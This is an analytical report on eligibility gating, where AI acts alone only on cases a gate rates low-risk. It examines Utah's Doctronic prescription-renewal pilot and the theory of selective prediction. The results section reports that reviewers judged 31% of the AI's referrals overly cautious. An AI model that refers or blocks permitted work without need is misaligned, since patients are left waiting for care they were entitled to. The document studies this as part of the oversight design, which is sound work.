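# Eligibility gating as a safety strategy for using AI on low-risk cases only

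## What eligibility gating is and the argument for it

Eligibility gating means letting an AI system act alone only on cases that a prior check has classed as low-risk, while people decide the rest. In medicine, it lies between two older practices: having a clinician oversee every use of a prediction model, and having no oversight at all. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, a paper on clinical prediction, describes a "middle ground" in which the model handles the easy cases and leaves the difficult ones to an expert. Governments have begun to use eligibility gating too. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has a tool that approves eligibility for the most routine visitor-record applications and passes all others to an officer, according to the department's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Utah is testing whether an AI system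 from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for drugs on a permitted list.

The *eligibility gate* is the rule, person or model that decides whether a case goes to the AI or to a human. An *admitted case* is one the gate lets the AI handle without a human decision, and a *referred case* is one it sends to a human. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the gate admits, and *selective risk* is the error rate among admitted cases. If a clinic receives 10,000 renewal requests, the gate admits 6,000 and the AI gets 30 of those wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 0.5%. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys the formal theory behind these two measures, which trade off against each other. Selective risk counts every error equally, but if one of the 30 errors is on a *gate miss*, meaning a high-risk case that the gate admitted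 as low-risk, it could do more damage than the other 29 together.

### Three kinds of gate

The simplest gate is a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted drugs. Anyone can read the list in advance, and the AI cannot change it. But the list sorts cases only by drug, and two patients who take the same tablet may face very different risks.

Another kind of gate is a judgement about the individual case, made by a person or a second model. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) give an example from pathology in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. Their tool, COBIx, classifies biopsies from the large bowel. If COBIx finds a biopsy normal but the doctor who performed the endoscopy saw something abnormal, a pathologist must look at it. A pathologist must also look at the biopsy if the patient has had a transplant, because such patients can develop a rare condition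 that COBIx never learned to detect. This kind of gate catches things that no list could, provided the patient's history is on file and correct.

The third kind of gate relies on the model's own confidence. When its confidence score falls below a threshold, the model itself decides not to answer or act on the case, which is called *abstention*. This gate needs no extra information, but it can fail at the same time as the model it guards, and Jia and colleagues point out that neural networks are often overconfident. Confidence also measures only how likely an error is. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a paper on routing requests between language models, tools and people, argues that a router should weigh the consequence of a mistake as well as its probability. Jia and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier medical design that left every confident prediction to the AI, on the grounds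 that some decisions need a person however confident the model is.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls a gate that works independently of the model a "separated rejector". It filters cases before they reach the predictor. Engineers can add one to an existing system, and the reason for each decision is clear afterwards. But because the filter doesn't account for the predictor's particular mistakes, it often sorts cases less well. Designers can also combine an independent filter with a check on the model's confidence. COBIx, for example, would report a biopsy on its own only if the slide came from an adult's colon or rectum, the software rated it normal with high confidence, and the endoscopy was also normal.

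### Triage, decision support and full review

Gating differs from related approaches in that no person decides an admitted case. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, make the same distinction in their five-level scale of clinical autonomy. They separate software that prepares an order for a clinician to authorise from software that acts within set bounds without anyone authorising the individual case.

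Triage only orders a queue. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, specifies that radiological triage software "does not remove cases from a reading queue". If such software misses an urgent scan, a radiologist reads it late, but if a gate makes the same mistake, perhaps nobody reads it at all. IRCC uses both gating and triage, since other tools in the department only sort study-permit files into bins for suitable officers. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, published by New Canadian Media, reports that, according to a study and immigration lawyers' experience, automated sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal.

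In decision support, the software informs a human, who always makes the decision. The US entry for software that detects and diagnoses disease on scans rules out using it to replace a clinician's complete review. Human review of every output automates more, because the AI produces the decision and a person approves or rejects it each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such oversight as often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system more than its performance warrants. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may protect people less than expected.

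### Distribution shift and risk drift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases on which developers tested a system and the mix it now receives. *Risk drift* is a change in a single case's risk after the gate has admitted it. Either can occur without the other.

A service that renews blood-pressure tablets could face both risk drift and distribution shift. Risk drift occurs if a patient becomes pregnant two months after the gate admitted her request, because her tablets may now endanger the fetus. The service faces distribution shift if its developers tested it on people who see a family doctor every year and it now attracts people who have not seen one for a decade. A *recheck*, which repeats the eligibility decision on a case already admitted, could catch the pregnancy, but it would not show whether the original test results hold for the new users.

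### The safety argument in six premises

The argument for gating as a safety strategy is that a deployment with a gate is at least as safe as the arrangement it replaces. This conclusion depends on six premises.

- P1: The gate can recognise low-risk cases from what it sees.
- P2: The AI errs rarely enough on those cases, and its operators can show this beforehand.
- P3: An admitted case stays low-risk until the AI's part in it is over.
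- P4: Tomorrow's admitted cases resemble the ones in the test.
- P5: Somebody notices failures among admitted cases in time to act.
- P6: People handle referred cases at least as well as before.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *c* be coverage, and let *a* and *r* be the average harm per admitted and per referred case once the gate is in use. Let *a*₀ and *r*₀ be the average harm that the same two groups of cases would have suffered under the old arrangement. Gating is at least as safe overall when

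*c·a* + (1 − *c*)·*r* ≤ *c·a*₀ + (1 − *c*)·*r*₀.

The first four premises keep *a* low, P5 limits how long it can stay high unnoticed, and P6 keeps *r* from rising above *r*₀. Without P6, the overall rate of serious errors could rise even if the AI is safer on admitted cases than the people it replaced. For example, if coverage is 60% and the AI halves serious errors on admitted cases from 2 to 1 per thousand, but errors on referred cases rise from 10 to 12 per thousand, the overall rate rises from 5.2 to 5.4 per thousand.

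P1 and P2 can fail separately. An AI system may be excellent on low-risk cases while the gate admits dangerous ones, and a perfect gate is of little use if the AI handles simple cases badly. P2 also requires proof. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of how to choose rules for releasing AI answers without review, relies on expert evaluations during a pilot to judge whether a rule is safe, even when the rule clearly automates the desired share of the work. Testing more thresholds spreads the same pilot observations across more candidates.

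P5 is harder to meet than it looks, because gating removes the person who would have noticed mistakes. The outcome data have *selective labels*, meaning they exist only for the cases that an earlier decision selected for examination. The direct remedy is a *random audit*, in which people fully review a random sample of admitted cases. A failure of P5 doesn't harm anyone by itself, but it leaves the operators unable to tell whether the other premises still hold.

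P6 is easy to forget because the AI does not decide the cases it passes on. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that an abstention rate alone does not show what happens to those cases. People may not treat them just as before. In an experiment reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, missing more of what was there. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, which models a gate for mammograms, leaves the effect on how radiologists read the remaining images to future trials. Jia and colleagues describe a slower effect. Clinicians learn on simple cases, so if the AI takes most of those, the next generation may have a poorer sense of what normal looks like.

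### The case for gating

The best argument for gating is that it can cap the harm of any one error even when no one knows precisely how often the AI errs. An assistant that can draft an explanation of a refund but not issue one cannot pay out money wrongly, whatever its accuracy. IRCC's tool can approve applications but not refuse them, so it cannot turn an applicant down by mistake. Abbas and colleagues build this idea into their method of comparing systems by setting a maximum probability for each severe kind of failure, which no gain in speed or cost can override. Designers need to understand the task to limit what is at stake, and that is usually easier than understanding the model well enough to limit its error rate. The cap depends on P1 and applies only to single errors, so a small mistake that the software repeats in thousands of admitted cases can still add up to a large harm.

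Gating also frees scarce experts. Jia and colleagues argue that when AI only supports clinicians, people who are already overworked also have to check the software in every case. Biopsies of the large bowel make up about 10% of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and about 30 to 40% of these biopsies are normal. If software reported some of the normal ones without a pathologist, pathologists could turn to complex cases and patients would get their results sooner. Jia and colleagues concede that this saves less time than the number of cases suggests, because pathologists finish normal samples fastest.

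Gating also allows evidence to build up before autonomy widens. The plan in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) starts with a physician approving every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, moves to review soon after the prescription goes out, and ends with random sampling. In the first phase, the state can compare the AI's decisions with a physician's on real patients while the physician can still stop a mistake. Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case" for such steps, a document that ties a system's authority to evidence from that particular deployment, together with controls that suspend or downgrade its actions when the supporting conditions fail. An early phase cannot supply evidence about cases the gate excluded at the time, so the AI has no record on the cases that each widening of the gate brings in.

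### Safe compared with what

No way of handling cases is free of error, so "safe" and "rarely enough" have to be judged against some alternative. The choice of alternative affects how strict the standard is, as British law on self-driving vehicles shows. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three standards that the Law Commissions, the official advisers on law reform, had put forward: a competent and careful human driver, a driver who never causes an accident through fault, and the average driver. The average includes distracted and drunk drivers, so it is the easiest standard to meet. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles aimed at making the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and at making roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The government proposes to go no higher than the careful and competent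 driver, partly because a stricter standard would delay the vehicles' introduction, and with it any reduction in deaths they might bring.

Current medical practice is often less impressive than people imagine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares AI renewals with how renewals already happen. Covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue after only a limited look at recent laboratory values. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually lack, and most states let a pharmacist issue an emergency refill from the dispensing history. The memorandum also explains why this comparison is an incomplete defence. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them, and missing information matters most in long-term illness. Precise national figures on how carefully clinicians review each renewal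 are scarce, so any estimate of the human baseline is partly guesswork.

For some patients, the realistic alternative to using AI is delay or no treatment. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and by one estimate 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Researchers have associated the failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), reports that only one in four US patients with high blood pressure has it under control, although effective drugs are cheap. These numbers measure the problem but not how much gating would help, since people stop taking tablets for many reasons that a quicker renewal does not address. They do mean that the same gate could improve care for a patient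 without a doctor and worsen it for a patient who has a good one.

The comparison also has to use the same cases for the AI and for people. A gate picks out the easy cases, on which people seldom err either, so comparing the AI's selective risk with the human error rate for all cases makes the AI look better than it is. A pathologist who read only the biopsies that COBIx would admit would probably make few mistakes too, and the software has to match that low rate.

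## What counts as low-risk, tested on Utah's automated prescription renewals

According to P1, a gate can identify low-risk cases from the information it receives. Whether that is true depends on what "low-risk" means. Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals is a good test because the state has published the contract, the drug list and much of the argument about both. The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. In an attached proposal, Doctronic described routine refills as a "lower risk patient encounter" that merits less regulatory scrutiny. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that Utah hoped to learn where AI can work responsibly in "low-risk interactions in medicine". Neither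 description specifies which part of the risk is low.

### Error, harm and the chance to undo it

The risk of a case has three components: how likely the AI is to make an error, how much harm the error would do, and whether someone would notice and undo it in time. If *p* is the probability of an error, *u* the chance that an error goes uncorrected and *s* the harm of an uncorrected error, the expected harm of a case is

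*p* × *u* × *s*.

An example with invented numbers shows that an easier case can carry more risk. Suppose the AI renews a blood thinner for a patient who has taken it without trouble for years. It errs in 1 of 1,000 such renewals, half of the errors go uncorrected, and each uncorrected error does 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 0.5 units per renewal. Choosing between two similar acne creams is harder, and the AI picks the less effective one in 1 case out of 5. But nine in ten patients who get the wrong cream notice that it isn't working and ask for the other, and an uncorrected error does only 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02 units. The AI errs 200 times as often on the cream, yet the expected harm from the blood thinner is 25 times as high. A gate that sorted cases by the model's confidence would admit the blood thinner and refer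 the cream.

When choosing pilots, Utah officials are less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm is to undo, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The rule doesn't cover whether anyone would notice the error, and an unnoticed error stays in place however easy it would be to fix. Doctronic's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, for example. A doctor can lower an excessive dose in a minute, but the patient may feel nothing unusual, and the mistake can continue for a long time if nobody orders a blood test.

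In the Utah pilot, the physician who wrote the original prescription is best placed to notice a mistake but may not hear of the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the physician gets no alert and that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. The company does send its refill data to Surescripts, a network that holds patients' medication histories, so the renewal shows up in any connected health record. Doctors will see it when they next open the record, which could be months later. Pharmacists find out sooner because the agreement requires Doctronic to mark every AI renewal as such.

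A case that is easy for a doctor can be hard for a model. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's system cannot. Software may be better at other tasks, such as consistently checking a long list of medicines for interactions. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and takes this as a sign that the work is routine. But a doctor who renews without a conversation may know the patient or have the chart open. That knowledge makes the renewal easy, and an AI without it faces a harder case.

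### How the gate works

A patient first opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard for identity checks. The check stops one person from using several accounts to collect extra medication.

The patient then uploads a photo of an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Software reads the drug, the dose and the prescribing details, and compares the name with the patient's verified identity. If it can't make a match, it turns the patient away and provides an email address for technical support. Under the agreement, these cases do not go to a physician, so they are neither admitted nor referred. A patient with a smudged label could go without medicine, and neither coverage nor selective risk would measure that harm.

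Next, the system searches Surescripts for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a provider licensed in Utah takes over. The checks so far confirm that the person and the prescription are genuine and current, but they provide little evidence about whether the patient should still be taking the drug.

The AI addresses that question with an eight-part interview. It confirms the drug, its dose and how the patient takes it, then asks which condition it treats and whether it is working. It screens for side effects and for interactions with other medicines and supplements. It asks about recent changes in health, including whether the patient has had any lab tests that were due. The last two parts cover allergies and current symptoms. Nearly all of this depends on what the patient knows. Someone whose kidneys have been failing without symptoms can answer every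 question honestly and still misinform the AI about their health.

The agreement allows the AI to renew only drugs on a list of 192 entries. The list includes vitamin E, melatonin and the allergy drug loratadine, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone, the diabetes drug glimepiride and, originally, the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. It excludes controlled substances. The AI cannot start a treatment or change a dose, and each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients may have only a limited number of refills before they must see a clinician, though the agreement doesn't give the number for each drug. These limits reduce the severity of a single error, because a wrong renewal runs out after three months at most.

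The system must automatically refer a case if its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", if information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. The agreement contains no values for the thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell which patients would be referred for exceeding them. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians. A language model also reviews every conversation for quality and safety.

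Apart from the drug list, the gate is largely the AI's own judgement, because deciding that a renewal is appropriate is nearly the same as deciding that the case is low-risk. When the AI wrongly renews a prescription, it has usually also let through a case the gate should have stopped, so one misjudgement can break both P1 and P2.

### The three review phases

For the first 250 patients, the agreement requires a physician to review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, counts this review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

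Other accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase. The state's FAQ reports a contract change and describes only two phases for refill pilots.

| Source | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, signed agreement | Physicians review every renewal before issue, for 250 patients | Physicians review every decision after issue, for 1,000 patients | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals monthly |
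| Utah Department of Commerce, reply to the medical board, April 2026 | Physicians approve every renewal before issue | Clinicians review soon after issue | Random sampling |
| Fierce Healthcare | Physicians check the AI's work | The company checks 10% of cases | Random sampling |
| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, FAQ | Physicians review every refill before issue, until a medication group reaches 250 filled prescriptions | The AI may send refills straight to the pharmacist | Not described |

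The signed agreement is the best source for the original plan. Under it, physicians would check the renewals of all 1,000 patients in phase two, the first period when the AI acts alone, rather than the about 100 patients that a 10% sample would cover.

The unit of counting has also changed. The agreement counts patients, but the FAQ describes the old condition as 250 filled prescriptions in total. Fewer than 250 people could reach that number, since Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost at once for a second or third drug. Under the new condition, each medication group needs 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move to phase two. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the agreement, the total is 2,250 prescriptions. This test is stricter because problems with blood thinners can no longer be masked by hundreds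 of uneventful allergy renewals, although how much 250 reviewed cases can prove about rare failures is a separate question.

The agreement lists the measures of success for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician and, in phase three, customer satisfaction. It sets no pass mark for any of them. The FAQ says that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. The Utah Department of Commerce did set pass marks for Legion Health, another company in the refill programme: more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

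### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Reviewers thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

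Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 for renewal. The first physician would approve about 655 of these and question 65, and about 22 would satisfy neither physician. Reviewers would call about 87 of the 280 referrals unnecessary. The actual counts may be much lower. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, so nobody can calculate how much chance might have affected these percentages.

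Agreement measures whether a physician would have made the same decision from the information the AI gathered. It is useful evidence that the AI reasons acceptably from its own notes, but much weaker evidence that the patient was low-risk, because a reviewer who relies on those notes will miss whatever the interview missed. The 9% are a possible sign of this problem, since those reviewers said they needed more than the notes contained. A stronger test would give other physicians the same patients' full medical records and count how many renewals they would refuse.

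The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which gains if its system moves to the next phase. Their judgements may still be right, but this is a reason for others to repeat them, and the state has started an independent review. Measuring agreement also counts every disagreement equally, whether the drug is a vitamin or a blood thinner. Grading disagreements by medical risk is more informative. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that Doctronic had done this using a published scale, and that no disagreement rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". However, Doctronic assigned the grades itself, and they cover only the disagreements that came to light.

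The 97% figure rests on a lenient standard. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A second review of the approved renewals would probably have produced some objections too. In 6 of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician objected and the second approved. If the two physicians are interchangeable, there should be about 6 more that the first approved but the second would have objected to. Both would then approve about 85 of the 100, only one would approve about 12, and neither would approve 3. The approval rate is therefore about 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from both physicians, one particular physician, or at least one of the two.

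The choice matters most for safety when a renewal is dangerous. If each physician, working independently, has an 80% chance of spotting the danger, a single reviewer would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous renewals. With two reviewers, 36% would count as appropriate if one approval is enough, but only 4% would if one objection is enough to stop a renewal.

There is also a reasonable case for the lenient figure, because physicians differ in how cautious they are, and a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This fits the estimate above, which implies that two physicians would reach the same verdict on about 88% of the recommended renewals. The AI seems to be within the normal range of medical opinion, at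 least among these physicians and on this information. But physicians disagree often enough that an AI that approved a few additional dangerous renewals could have about the same agreement rate.

Doctronic's 91% would fall short of Legion Health's 98% standard, if the two measures count the same thing. But if two physicians agree with each other only about 88% of the time, even an excellent system would struggle to reach 98%. The state would need to know how often its reviewers disagree before it could set a sensible pass mark.

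The referrals suggest that the gate is cautious, which the state welcomes. Its data sheet says that reducing overcaution would improve access but that officials "aren't rushing to see that happen". Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would change which cases are admitted, so the existing results would be partly out of date.

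The status page reported no serious safety incidents, but this is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone, since a physician reviewed every recommendation in phase one before it reached the pharmacy. Outside testers who tried to defeat the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and noted that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because the company will measure most of them in later phases.

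### Whether every renewal is a reassessment

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It mainly argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, in which the clinician considers the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this assessment, it said, patients who keep refilling can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) similarly argued in May that renewals often require individual judgement, for instance about overdue laboratory tests or new side effects, and are too risky to automate as if they were paperwork. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and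 continued physician oversight.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot a day after the board's letter. It said the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care", citing the limits on what the AI may renew, the automatic referrals and the physician who reviews each renewal in phase one. Doctronic made a similar point in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, and promised continued physician involvement after the first phase. The phase-one review is a good answer to a demand for immediate suspension. But it fails as a defence of gating, because a person still decides every case in phase one and the board is concerned about what happens when that stops.

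Supporters also point to the harm of missed medication. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and faces a higher risk of stroke or heart attack in the meantime. Pavelle attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal would not help much. Still, referring a case delays the renewal, and for a patient with no doctor the harm from that delay could easily outweigh the risk of renewing a well-tolerated drug for another month.

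The two sides are closer on the central question than their letters suggest. The agreement calls the interview a "comprehensive medical assessment" and requires it before every renewal, so Doctronic and the state have accepted in practice that a renewal involves a reassessment. The board does not show that software cannot carry one out. The two sides still disagree about whether an AI that talks to a patient online has enough information to do it properly.

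The dispute also concerns who pays for a mistake. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for harm from AI renewals. A company that has to pay when its gate misses a risky case has more reason to refer doubtful cases.

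### What a dispensing record lacks

The same memorandum examines the information problem in detail. Surescripts can show what a pharmacy dispensed and when, but a full health record also contains test results, vital signs, diagnoses, allergic reactions and other clinicians' notes. For instance, a hospital may have stopped a drug last week while the old prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. The memorandum describes several such gaps, and each applies to some drugs on Doctronic's list.

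| Missing information | Why it matters for a renewal | Examples on Doctronic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Failing kidneys clear some drugs too slowly | Metformin, lisinopril |
| Liver tests | Some cholesterol drugs can affect the liver | Atorvastatin, simvastatin |
| Long-term blood sugar | Treatment may be too weak or too strong | Glipizide, glimepiride |
| Thyroid tests | They show whether the dose is right | Levothyroxine |
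| Salts in the blood | Diuretics can disturb them | Chlorthalidone, furosemide, spironolactone |
| A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder | Some antidepressants can set off mania | Sertraline, fluoxetine |
| A recent pregnancy | The drug can harm the fetus | Lisinopril |

A patient may know some of these things and mention them in the interview. But few people can state their potassium level, and an interview cannot supply a result if the test was never done. The office concedes that one conversation with an AI and one Surescripts query do not reliably capture such changes, and that the pilot treats the long-term illnesses in which they matter most.

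The office considered three responses. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record from another provider or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the platform. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend these steps and record why a patient declined, but would allow the renewal either way. Option C would change nothing. The office recommended option B.

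One reason it gives is that many ordinary renewals are based on equally little information. Another is that the pilot would produce useful data, including on why patients decline to share records and on a self-selected group of users. It also cites access, because many adults in Utah have no primary care provider and so may have no record to retrieve. But option A would let those patients take the free appointment instead, so it would exclude only people who declined that too. Option B keeps patients eligible even if they offer neither a record nor a conversation with a clinician, and the AI knows least about these patients.

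The drug list does not support the office's remaining reason for option B. The office says the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, and concludes that the medicines for which a full record would matter most are already excluded. Medical Economics described the pilot in the same way in January. But the list includes levothyroxine, metformin, spironolactone and furosemide, and doctors commonly order regular blood tests for patients taking any of them. The memorandum also contradicts the office's claim. It uses metformin to show why kidney tests matter, and its final pages propose that Doctronic have a recent blood test on file for patients who take the diuretic chlorthalidone, and current laboratory values before it releases the clot-preventing drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel.

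The claim is more defensible if the office meant only drugs that need particularly close blood monitoring. The list excludes warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, so it does remove some of the most dangerous renewals. But it still includes renewals for which a test result would change the decision, so the argument that a fuller record would add little is weak.

Expert review improved the drug list but let through at least one drug that the state later considered unsuitable. Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch, and Doctronic dropped several higher-risk drugs on their advice. Flecainide stayed on the list, and the office proposed removing it only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The FAQ now lists flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, as removed, which leaves 190 of the original 192 entries.

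The office proposed a more specific gate for the blood thinners. Before each refill, the AI would ask about unusual bruising or bleeding, possible symptoms of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as ibuprofen or aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These questions fit the drugs' particular dangers much better than one interview for all 192 drugs, and a reader can tell in advance which answers will lead to a referral. The proposal also includes a timetable of repeat visits and tests for several drugs.

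### New pilots in October 2026

The Doctronic agreement was due to run until October 2026. According to the FAQ, continuing it after that requires a decision by the office. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The published results therefore show how the AI performs when a physician checks each renewal, but not how admitted cases fare without that check.

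Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state has approved three new pilots that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. August AI will handle prescription refills, and Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Neither pilot had started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The third pilot, run by Nolla Health, started in September. Its AI examines facial images and clinical data from adults with acne and issues first prescriptions for creams and gels.

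A first prescription is riskier than a renewal in one respect, because the AI has to judge a condition that no doctor has diagnosed. But a mistake with an acne cream usually does little harm, the patient can see the result, and stopping the treatment is simple. Nolla's pilot may therefore be safer per case than renewing a blood thinner, even if its AI errs more often. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases, a figure that has the same limits as Doctronic's.

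Nolla's gate is also easier to inspect. The FAQ lists fixed rules that block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne by a standard score, or have organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drug. The AI may not prescribe oral medicines. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the whole system to full physician review.

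Accounts of Nolla's review phases differ, as they do for Doctronic. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a first phase in which one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, followed by daily reviews of issued prescriptions for the next 500 patients and weekly reviews of a sample after that. The FAQ requires two independent physicians in the first stage, and the AI can issue prescriptions before review only after at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases. Reviews would then be weekly, followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

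Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises questions Utah cannot settle. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and it is unclear whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

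## Selective prediction and what it can guarantee

Under P2, the AI rarely errs on the cases it handles alone, and its operators can show this beforehand. In Utah, the evidence so far is the share of renewals that physicians agreed with. Selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, offers stricter evidence. Engineers have worked on it since at least the 1950s, when they were designing machines to read printed characters. There is now an exact rule for deciding which cases to refer and a method for proving a limit on the error rate, but both depend on conditions that a deployed system can easily violate.

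### The selective predictor

A selective predictor is a pair of functions, (*f*, *g*). For a case *x*, *f*(*x*) is the AI's decision, and *g*(*x*) is 1 if the gate admits the case and 0 if it refers it. With a confidence-based gate, *g*(*x*) is 1 when the score is above the threshold. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, write the two standard measures as

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

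where E means the average over all cases, *y* is the correct answer, and *ℓ* is 1 if the AI's decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. For the clinic in the earlier example, the second formula gives 0.003/0.6 = 0.5%.

Because *g* is 0 for every referred case, the AI's performance on those cases has no effect on selective risk. An AI that performs very poorly on hard cases can still have a very low selective risk if the gate refers those cases. Engineers can therefore lower selective risk by improving either the AI or the gate.

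### Chow's rule

Referring a case also takes up resources, at least an expert's time. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when referral is worthwhile, and the answer is now called Chow's rule.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI gets a particular case wrong, *C* the cost of an error and *d* the cost of a referral. Admitting the case has an expected cost of *p* × *C*, and referring it costs *d*. The gate should therefore refer the case when

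*p* × *C* > *d*, or equivalently when *p* > *d*/*C*.

If admitting one case doesn't affect the loss from any other, choosing the option with the lower loss for each case minimizes the total loss.

Suppose an error causes 500 units of harm, which fits the earlier blood thinner example, and a referral is as bad as 5 units. The gate should then admit a case only if the AI's chance of error is below 5/500, or 1%. A typical blood thinner renewal has an expected harm of only 0.5 units, so the gate admits it. For a patient with failing kidneys, the chance of error might be 3%. Admitting that case would cause 15 units of harm on average, so the gate refers it. An error on the acne cream causes only 0.1 units of harm on average, so a referral would be worse than letting the AI decide, even if the AI always picked the wrong cream.

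This version of the rule assumes that the human reviewer is always right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds the reviewer's errors to the cost of a referral. If the reviewer gets 1% of referred cases wrong, each referral costs 5 + 0.01 × 500 = 10 units, and the threshold doubles to 2%.

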